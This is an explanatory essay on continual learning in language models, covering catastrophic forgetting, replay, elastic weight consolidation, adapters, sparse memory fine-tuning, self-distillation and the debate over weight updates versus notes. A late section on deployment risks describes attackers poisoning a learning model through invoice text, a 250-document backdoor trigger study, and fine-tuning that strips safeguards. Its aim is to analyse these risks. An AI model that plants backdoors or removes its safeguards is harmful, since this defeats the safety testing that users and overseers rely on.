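If a model succeeds only with the help of its notes, it is unclear whether to credit the model or the whole system. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, discuss a similar question about people. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook where he writes whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this claim, that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain, the more contentious part of their argument.

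The argument covers only notebooks used the way Otto uses his. He always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts what he finds there, and wrote the entries himself because he had accepted them as true. An agent that keeps its own notes and loads them at the start of each session comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. LightMem is further from meeting them, since its search missed the relevant new information in about a third of the requests for plans. A skill file written by an engineer fails the last condition because no experience led the agent to accept its contents.

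Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss searchable stores as a way of disguising missing memory, but Clark and Chalmers's example of Otto and his notebook gives a reason not to exclude them automatically. A company that wants to replace or assist an office worker would naturally judge the whole system, since it will never use the model alone. However, Clark and Chalmers argue only about where a belief is located. They don't show that a notebook could let Otto improve at his job, or address who should get the credit if somebody else filled in the pages.

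That second question matters because engineers may have supplied the intelligence for a particular task, as Chollet says of chess programmers. A separate experiment by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab shows how large this contribution can be. They gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems in five fields and measured the percentage it solved on its own, as a recursive language model, and with added hints on how to break the problems into parts.

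| | All fields | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive harness | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive harness with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The overall score rose by 27 points, 15 of them due to the hints. In chess the model hardly needed the hints, because it had already found an effective way to use the harness. In maths and computer science the harness alone made the model's performance much worse, and the suitable method came from the hints. A single overall score doesn't distinguish gains from methods the system found itself, as in chess, from gains that relied on the researchers' advice, as in maths.

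It would be unreasonable to forbid all human help, since employees also use software that other people wrote and procedures that their predecessors worked out. Not every harness is tailored to a task. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the instructions for a recursive model explain where the text is stored and how to call other models on parts of it, which would be equally useful for contracts or computer code. Human help matters only when people have solved part of the particular task in advance. In Chollet's terms, that kind of help belongs to the system's priors.

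A fair test would therefore use the same general harness for tasks that its designers did not foresee. The designers would submit the model, memory software, tools and standing instructions, and could not change them afterwards. An independent group would then choose sequences of tasks from several unrelated fields, such as a museum's loan records, a repair workshop's fault reports and the rules of an invented sport. The system could write any notes and programs, but nobody could add hints, categories or skill files for a particular sequence.

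The evaluators would measure how much each system gains from its accumulated notes. Some facts would change halfway through without notice, like the cyclist's broken leg, and some early tasks would return weeks later. For comparison, people with the same tools and an ordinary notebook would do the same work. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 already apply part of this idea, since Astra's harness was general and its builders had not seen the games. But each game tests learning only within a session.

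If a system kept improving across all the sequences, critics could no longer attribute its success to engineers who had prepared for the task, and keeping its memory in files would be a poor reason to disqualify it. If it improved only in fields where someone had designed the right categories, critics would have a good case that it still depended on people for the hardest part of the learning.

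## Can a model be trained further without losing what it knows?

Further training might preserve a skill that is too subtle to write down in notes, because it changes the weights that produce every answer. But those weights also store the model's other abilities, so training that improves one can ruin others. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and it remains a major obstacle to building models that learn from experience.

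### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A very small model shows how forgetting happens. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and for an input (x₁, x₂) its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2. The weights (1, 1) solve this task.

A developer then trains the model only on task B, where the input (1, 0) should give 3. At first the output is 1, too low by 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The second input is 0, so w₂ doesn't change. If each step corrects half the error, w₁ goes from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on towards 3. With weights (3, 1), the model solves task B, but on task A it now gives 4 instead of 2.

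The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on B alone could not find these weights, because B does not depend on w₂. The model therefore failed because of the order of training, not a lack of capacity. A language model has billions of weights, and presumably many settings of them would preserve its old abilities and add a new one, but ordinary training on new data is not set up to find those settings.

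### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The oldest remedy, called replay, is to mix examples of earlier tasks into the new training. In the small model, the developer could alternate between the two tasks and correct each error fully. Starting from (3, 1), the weights after the first three rounds would be (3, 0), (3, −0.5) and (3, −0.75), approaching the solution to both tasks.

Replay works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model has to rehearse more material as it gains experience. They add that modern models go through many rounds of training, which makes it hard to choose what to rehearse. A company that fine-tunes an open model usually can't replay the original training data, because most developers don't publish it.

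Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. (Demis Hassabis was one of the co-authors.) When the model trains on task B, it minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the model's answers on task A are to changes in that weight. The protection keeps weights that are important for task A close to their old values and lets unimportant ones move freely.

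The method reduced forgetting in the original experiments, but it fails on the two-weight model. Both weights matter equally for task A, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, training ends at (2, 1), which gives 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so both answers are wrong by 1. Changing λ shifts error from one task to the other, but the total stays at 2. The formula protects each weight separately, but task A only needs the sum of the weights to stay at 2. A version that accounted for pairs of weights would find (3, −1), but a model with 8 billion weights has about 32 billion billion pairs.

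### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, even if it has forgotten nothing. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause is units getting stuck at an output of zero. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If training makes a unit's combined input negative for every example, ordinary training can't fix it, because small changes to its weights no longer affect its output.

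In one experiment from a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training. The software keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, measured as the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally replaces a few of the least useful units. The new units get random incoming weights, so they can learn something different, and outgoing weights of zero, so they don't change the network's current answers. The software also protects new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful.

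Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, since a unit that seems useless now may have mattered for an old task. The networks in these experiments were also far smaller than language models. Developers who start each round of fine-tuning from the same base model can mostly avoid the problem, but a model that trained on its own experience for years might not.

### Changing fewer weights

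If training changes only a few weights, it should disturb less of what the model already knows. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter, leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If the adapter's matrices B and A have only 32 columns and 32 rows respectively, training sets about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly but also removes everything the model learned through it.

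Lin and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, found that a small add-on such as LoRA can still make a model forget a lot while it is in place. They compared LoRA and full fine-tuning with their own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, on models with about 1.3 billion weights. Their method requires a layer with a million memory slots. For each token, the model reads only a few of these slots, somewhat as attention reads the records of earlier tokens, but the contents of the slots are set by training.

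Before each update, the software scores every slot to find those specific to the new material:

score = share of current reads × log( ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background consists of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. If all 1,000 use a slot, it probably handles something general, such as grammar. The logarithm is then log(1001/1001) = 0, so training does not change the slot. A slot that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses gets a high score, and training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

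The models learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 500 slots open to change at each step. Afterwards, scores on a separate set of general questions had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning also taught the models the new facts at least as well as the other two methods did. Single facts needed few slots; for example, changing 25 was enough for the model to learn that the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

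Most existing models have no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to models after pretraining. The paper also reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Neither study shows that the method can teach a skill. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for isolated facts today, and that getting better at something like coding is a goal for later work.

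### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught a language model with 3 billion weights new skills in maths, chemistry and tool use, and taught a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new skill while their older abilities stayed nearly unchanged. With supervised fine-tuning, they reached similar scores on the new skill only by getting worse at older ones, especially when the new skill was maths.

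How far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's predicted forgetting better than the size of the changes to the weights, which was an unreliable predictor. The researchers measured this shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they differ. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

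They explain the pattern with a small network trained to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. For an even digit, any even number counts as a correct answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever correct answer the network is already most likely to give, so the network changes little. Supervised training might instead label a 4 as an 8, which is equally correct but requires a much larger change. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model.

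Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton University found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025). They also tested how recent the model's own answers must be to limit forgetting. Supervised training on answers from the original model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This takes less computation than generating them at every step.

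Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which much office work doesn't provide. When Dwarkesh Patel rewrites a model's paragraph, he supplies an example of good work but no score. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns from examples while staying close to the model's own answers. It uses two copies of the model. One, the teacher, sees the question and a worked example. The other, the student, sees only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The student gradually learns to do what the teacher does without needing the example, so what the model could do only in context is now stored in its weights.

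The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. "Old abilities" is the average score on six tests of general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. That average was 65.5 before the further training.

| New task | Score before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Old abilities after fine-tuning | Old abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
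| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught all three tasks better and preserved nearly all the old abilities on average. The loss was larger than average for following instructions after the chemistry training, where the score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, although ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 35.3. In another experiment, a model trained with self-distillation learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill as soon as training on the next began.

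The method depends on in-context learning, so it works better with larger models. On the chemistry task, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better on one with 7 billion and 7 points better on one with 14 billion. It might work even better on the much larger models that companies sell, though this experiment doesn't show that. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Student models sometimes picked up the teacher's habit of opening with "Based on the text", although they had no text.

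### Why a stored fact may be hard to use

After further training, a model can keep its old abilities and still be unable to use a fact it has just learned. Training on a sentence makes the model more likely to produce that sentence's words after similar text, but a later question may depend on the fact without resembling that text. If the fact is not in its context, the model has to recall it when it becomes relevant, sometimes in the middle of a chain of reasoning and without being asked for it.

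Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, found that a model may gain little from training on a text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on single passages and then asked it questions about them without showing the passage. Accuracy was 32.7% before training and 33.5% afterwards. When the model first wrote out some implications of the passage and trained on those too, accuracy rose to 39.7%. The model then doesn't have to work out those implications when it is asked a question.

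SEAL trains a model to write better training material for itself. The model drafts several versions, called self-edits. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on each one, tests the copies, and reinforces the self-edit that helped most. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages at once, accuracy reached 43.8%.

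SEAL also let a model with 1 billion weights choose how to train itself on puzzles from the first version of ARC. Its choices led to correct answers in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a known training method could solve them. SEAL still requires a lot of computation, since testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also doesn't prevent forgetting. As the model was trained on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

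Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can use new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 200,000 tokens of material about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. They then asked it direct questions about details, such as which regions an earthquake had affected, and indirect questions that depended on the same facts without mentioning them, such as which countries had needed international humanitarian aid that year.

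| How the model received the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

These results suggest that how hard it is for a model to use stored facts depends heavily on the training method and isn't a fixed limit of storing them in weights. But the best method only came close to how well the model did when given the right article. For facts like these, a good search tool would work equally well and be much easier to correct. The indirect questions also required only a small step beyond the articles, so they don't show whether the model could use its new knowledge in a long argument.

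### Weights that change during reading

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applies test-time training, which helped contestants solve ARC puzzles, to long texts. As the model reads, it trains some of its weights to predict the next token, which stores a compressed version of the text in them. Earlier training prepares the starting weights to make these quick updates useful. The time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens the method was 2.7 times faster than full attention. The paper's main experiments used models with about 3 billion weights.

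The Cartridges method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small key-value cache instead. It generates many practice conversations about a set of documents and adjusts the cache until the model answers as though it had the documents in its context. Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reported that it matched ordinary in-context learning with 38.6 times less memory, using models with up to 8 billion weights. A company could train one cartridge on its manuals and load it into every session, but would have to retrain it when the manuals changed.

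In 2025, Google researchers led by Ali Behrouz proposed a more general idea called nested learning. It treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, instead of combining a fast-changing context with fixed weights. In their experimental model, Hope, some parts update often and capture recent details, while slower parts should preserve more lasting patterns. Hope did well in tests of language modelling, reasoning and long inputs, but the versions tested had at most about 1.3 billion weights. Those tests don't show whether it could accumulate skills over months of work.

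### Eight methods under four kinds of change

Most of these studies compare a new method with a few older ones on tasks the researchers chose for it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and two collaborators, tested several kinds of method under one procedure. Most experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, without extended reasoning.

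| Family | Method | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GEPA | A standing instruction that a model rewrites after reviewing its results |
| Prompts | ACE | A playbook of advice |
| Supervised training | Ordinary fine-tuning | All the weights |
| Supervised training | Self-distillation (SDFT) | All the weights, with the previous version of the model as teacher |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | All the weights, by comparing groups of the model's own answers |
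| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | All the weights, from pairs of better and worse answers |
| Context compression | Cartridges | A small trained cache |
| Context compression | In-place test-time training | Some weights, with temporary changes for each input |

Each system learned in stages, and after each stage the researchers tested it on the material from every stage. They measured forgetting by comparing its final score on an early stage with its score just after learning that stage. They also compared its score on stages it had not yet reached with the untrained model's score, to see whether earlier learning helped with later stages.

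In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE also improved and then declined. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The two compression methods were more stable than the prompts but learned little. Each task required a different answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been confusion about format.

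The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and a set that had not. Scores ran from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO adapted to the changes, gaining 1.6 points on average and 6.2 in the second stage, without a matching loss on the unchanged facts. The study coined the term "catastrophic memorizing" for failing to revise an outdated belief while leaving the others intact.

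An appendix undermines part of this result. Many of the supposed changes only altered formatting or the order of a list. For the item "São Paulo twinned administrative body", the only accepted answer was Buenos Aires, although a city can have many twins. When the researchers removed such items and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but neither it nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the new facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The cleaner test therefore supports the claim that rewriting facts is difficult, but not the claim that self-distillation corrupts what the model already knew.

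In the third experiment, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years, ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance, and in-place test-time training averaged 46.9%. GRPO probably got worse because share prices are a very noisy reward, which can reinforce a bad prediction that happened to come true.

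These differences are less impressive than they look, because each year had only 50 test reports and fewer later years remained as training went on. If SDFT's 62% came from the last year alone, it was 31 correct predictions out of 50. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

The last experiment gave agents chains of dependent steps in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. It tested only two of the eight methods, each with a different model. ACE raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. It was not tested on a separate set of chains, so the gain may partly reflect familiarity with those particular chains. Qwen3-8B failed every chain of three or more steps before training. After fine-tuning on the successful work of larger models, it completed 40.0% of the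 three-step chains, 20.0% of the five-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains. Training can therefore transfer a skill into a small model, but this skill came from the larger models, not from the small model's own experience.

No method did best under every kind of change. The study concludes that continual learning is not a single ability, and that different changes call for different kinds of update. That is plausible, since a model should preserve its skills when it moves to a new field but overwrite a belief when a fact changes. However, several noisy tests would often produce different winners by chance. Chance could explain the share-price results, but the collapse of GEPA's financial score is too large to dismiss as noise.

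The study goes beyond its evidence when it also concludes that prompts alone are insufficient and models need "actual learning". GEPA and ACE had to put everything into one text that the model read for every question. The study didn't test a searchable store, which would let the model keep advice about finance and biology separate. It also adapted the training methods. The original self-distillation method shows the teacher a worked example, while this version used the previous model as the teacher, so the results don't directly test the original design.

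### Updating a model that people already use

Even a method that never caused forgetting would be awkward to use in a product with many customers. If they all shared one model, training it on one firm's day-first invoices would affect how it read dates for a firm that puts the month first. Each customer would therefore need some weights of its own. Llama-3-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so separate copies for 10,000 customers would take up 1.4 million gigabytes. Adapters are much smaller. A typical rank-16 adapter for this model would have about 207 million weights and take up 0.4 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would take up about 4,000 gigabytes.

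Separate copies would also waste computation. Providers save money by using one copy of the weights to process many customers' requests together. Separate full copies would make this impossible, and adapters make it more complicated. An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular model, so the provider would have to train it again for the next release, whereas notes can usually move to a new model unchanged.

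Training on customers' data creates a privacy risk if others can use the resulting weights. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to output names and phone numbers from its training text. A separate adapter for each customer would reduce this risk, but a company's adapter might still leak one employee's messages to another. Deleting one message from an adapter may also require retraining it without that message.

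A model that learns from use also gives attackers a way to change it. For example, a dishonest supplier could fill its invoices with text that teaches the model to approve them. Such an attack might need little text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger. Those documents were part of pretraining, and the experiment tested only gibberish, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could plant a subtler behaviour through everyday use. An auditor also can't check a model's weights for tampering by reading them, as they could with written notes.

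Further training can also invalidate earlier safety tests, as Yejin Choi warned. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could remove its safeguards, and that even harmless training data could weaken them. The Princeton study of forgetting included two sets of safety tests for this reason. Methods that keep a model close to its original answers should reduce the danger, but developers would still have to test each updated model. If 10,000 customers each had a model that was updated daily, that would mean 10,000 rounds of testing a day. Developers could test a sample, limit how far each model may drift, or return a model to an earlier version after a failure, but each option would either miss some problems or restrict what the model can learn.

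### Do any products learn this way?

The leading general assistants do not appear to update their weights continuously as people use them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems remain static after deployment, and Hassabis made the same complaint a month later. Both were describing the field in general, so their statements can't rule out an exception or a later change. The memory features in chat products aren't exceptions, because they save notes outside the model.

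Companies use customers' conversations and ratings to train later versions of their models, and some do this quickly for narrower products. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described training its autocompletion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, and releasing new versions several times a day. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

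Cursor's system shows that a company can update a model's weights within hours, based on how people use it. But the model only completes code, and Cursor trains and releases each version for all users. It can learn what programmers tend to accept, which is different from learning one manager's preferences and retaining them for a year.

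## Would closing the gaps require a new approach to AI?

Cursor keeps retraining its autocompletion model with ordinary methods, while Google's Hope is a new kind of network whose parts learn at different speeds. Both are attempts to make a model learn from new experience, so the claim that AI needs "a new approach" means little until someone says how much would have to change.

### From new software to a new kind of system

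The table orders the possible changes by how much of a current system developers would have to replace.

| Change | What developers would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better harnesses | Rewrite the software around an existing model | A searchable log of everything an agent has done |
| More training of the present kind | Give the model more tasks, including practice at keeping notes | Reinforcement learning in thousands of simulated workplaces |
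| Routine weight updates | Keep training a released model on its own experience, with known methods | Adapters, replay, self-distillation |
| New memory components | Add parts to the network that learn at their own speed | Sparse memory layers, Hope |
| A different learning rule or architecture | Build and train another kind of system from the start | A robot that learns only from its own actions |

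A practical test of whether closing a gap requires a new approach is whether a company could make the change to a model it already has. It could give the model a new harness, train it further or update it routinely. Adding new memory components means altering the network itself, and switching to a different architecture usually means training a new model from scratch.

One recent experiment doesn't fit this order well. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had GPT-6 Astra edit a small language model's weights directly. The Rio Times reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. This way of changing weights is new, but both models were of an existing kind. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably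 do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing the same.

Researchers also use the word "paradigm" for changes of very different sizes. In *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (March 2026), Hübotter called self-distillation "a new learning paradigm", but the method fine-tunes ordinary language models, so it belongs with routine weight updates. Two people could therefore both have self-distillation in mind and still disagree about whether continual learning needs a new paradigm or can be achieved with existing models.

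Other disagreements are real, including whether closing the gaps requires new algorithms. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe" and expects that scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". He expects better harnesses and more training to be enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, instead expects "some major update to how we do algorithms for LLMs" and thinks the field is three to five big papers away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually, which could be true whether Lambert or Karpathy is right.

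Dwarkesh Patel's position is more moderate than his talk of a breakthrough suggests. He argues that models must store what they learn in their weights, which known methods might be able to achieve.

### Patel's argument and its premises

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel says the AI companies are mainly betting that reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable results will produce a general problem solver. He objects that this training needs many trials, and that developers can't simulate many real tasks well enough to repeat them that often. He argues that the lessons of those tasks appear only when a model is in use, and that a growing context can't hold them all, so they must go back into the weights.

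There is good evidence that training needs many trials, but the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain. Patel's article says, without a calculation, that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. For language the gap seems smaller. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, very roughly 10 trillion words, or almost 70,000 times as much. But the model also learned far more facts and languages than any one person knows.

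Driving gives a similar figure. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its author passed a Florida driving test after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or over 130,000 times the author's 50. The comparison overstates people's advantage, since a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's cars have to drive better than a beginner.

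These figures describe systems that start with almost no knowledge. Fine-tuning a trained model takes far fewer examples, but even hundreds are too many when the model has to learn from rare events such as lawsuits or product launches.

Patel uses the idea of a "grindable" task to explain why developers can't supply the missing trials. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Adding a feature to software is ideal, because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy. Buying something on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. He also mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, and expects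 rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of Slack and Gmail. The slower progress at computer use is therefore weak evidence of a lasting barrier.

Elections and new businesses are better examples. Their results take months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to find out what won it. People learn without such reruns too, as Lyndon Johnson, Patel's example of a master politician, did from a limited number of campaigns. Tasks like these require a learner to get a lot out of a few experiences, but that alone isn't a reason to store the lessons in weights. Language models currently learn most from a single experience when it is in their context, as the invoice rule showed.

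Patel's next premise, that the most valuable lessons appear only when a model is in use, is true of local knowledge. No training set could include the exceptions that one manager makes for one supplier. Patel compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who gets endless case studies but never an internship, and he estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users without improving the model. This somewhat overstates the waste, because companies train later versions on some of their users' conversations, although those lessons arrive after a delay and are pooled across users. The experience that never reaches the model is mostly specific to one workplace, and employers have good reasons to keep it out of a model they share with competitors.

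The premise about context is also true. Six months of one person's work might fit into a future context window at great expense, but the experience of millions of users would not. An outside store could hold all of it, though, so Patel's argument also depends on his claim that written notes can't pass on real skill, which he repeats in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). Saved programs and improved skill files are counterexamples, so the claim can hold only for some skills.

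### Can scarce lessons reach the weights?

Patel's conclusion has a tension. If real experience is scarce and training needs many trials, ordinary training can't do much with that experience either. A model that has lost one court case has one example to train on, which is very little for a method that changes the weights in small steps. Training the lesson into the weights would help only if the update method worked with very few examples.

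Self-distillation may be a solution, because one worked example in the context can be enough to guide the training. The training still takes many steps, but the model can generate its own practice material, so an experience such as a lawsuit only has to happen once.

Georgia Tech's Synapse also turns a small amount of information into a large amount of training data. According to Inc. Russia, another language model writes news articles, questions, and correct and incorrect answers about a set of new events, and developers train the target model on this material. The researchers tested Synapse on invented events between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have known about. Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79.1% of the questions correctly after the update, compared with 53.7% for another method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed,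 and a database search worked better for those.

These methods have mainly passed on facts and fairly well-defined skills. If they can also pass on judgement, such as knowing when to settle a case, Patel's conclusion could be right without any new architecture. If they can't, his argument supports a new learning rule more than routine updates.

Cost is another limit, because a provider couldn't process many customers' requests together if each customer had separate weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests together. A large company might produce enough traffic for its own version of the weights, but serving a single user's personal version could be a hundred times less efficient. Adapters would avoid much of this problem, but if the lessons don't fit in an adapter, small customers may have to keep using notes even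 after weight updates work well.

### The case for learning within a session

Patel's opponents think a model may not need to change its weights at all. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei explains the reasoning, starting with the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and what it learned carried over poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, generalised much better. Amodei recalls giving such a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen.

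He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. It began with narrow tasks such as maths contests, moved on to code, and now covers many other kinds of work. If this produces general skills, as broad pretraining did, models could learn to pick up a new job from material in the context.

Amodei accepts that people don't need trillions of words to learn a language. He calls this a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A human brain begins with structure from evolution, whereas a network begins with random weights. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. The comparison could explain why pretraining needs so much data, but it doesn't show that in-context learning can replace what a person learns over months in a job.

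Patel replied by asking why companies build simulated environments to teach models how to use Slack if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise and doesn't aim to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't cover every possible sentence. On this account, companies could still want simulators for a model that learns quickly, but models should eventually need fewer simulators for each new program they master.

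The evidence on this in 2026 was mixed. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result shows that it can learn very efficiently within a session, but the games have checkable goals and fixed rules. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, says that efforts to make reinforcement learning generalise beyond easily checked tasks don't appear to be "hugely paying off". It describes models as uneven even within software engineering, with worse judgement than an intern in many areas. Amodei was less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said skills were already carrying over to such work.

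Better use of notes would also help the session-learning case. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, expects context and saved memories to become quite useful substitutes for weight updates during 2026 and 2027. It also describes a small test of judgement in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple in its context, while the open model Kimi K2.5 always found a way to mention it. But *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that Claude's memory feature routinely brings up irrelevant facts, for instance by connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. These are anecdotes about different set-ups, and neither shows how well current models choose what to remember.

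### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". In the remark quoted by Transformer, he didn't describe the evidence or say when he expected the problem to be solved. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more specific, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

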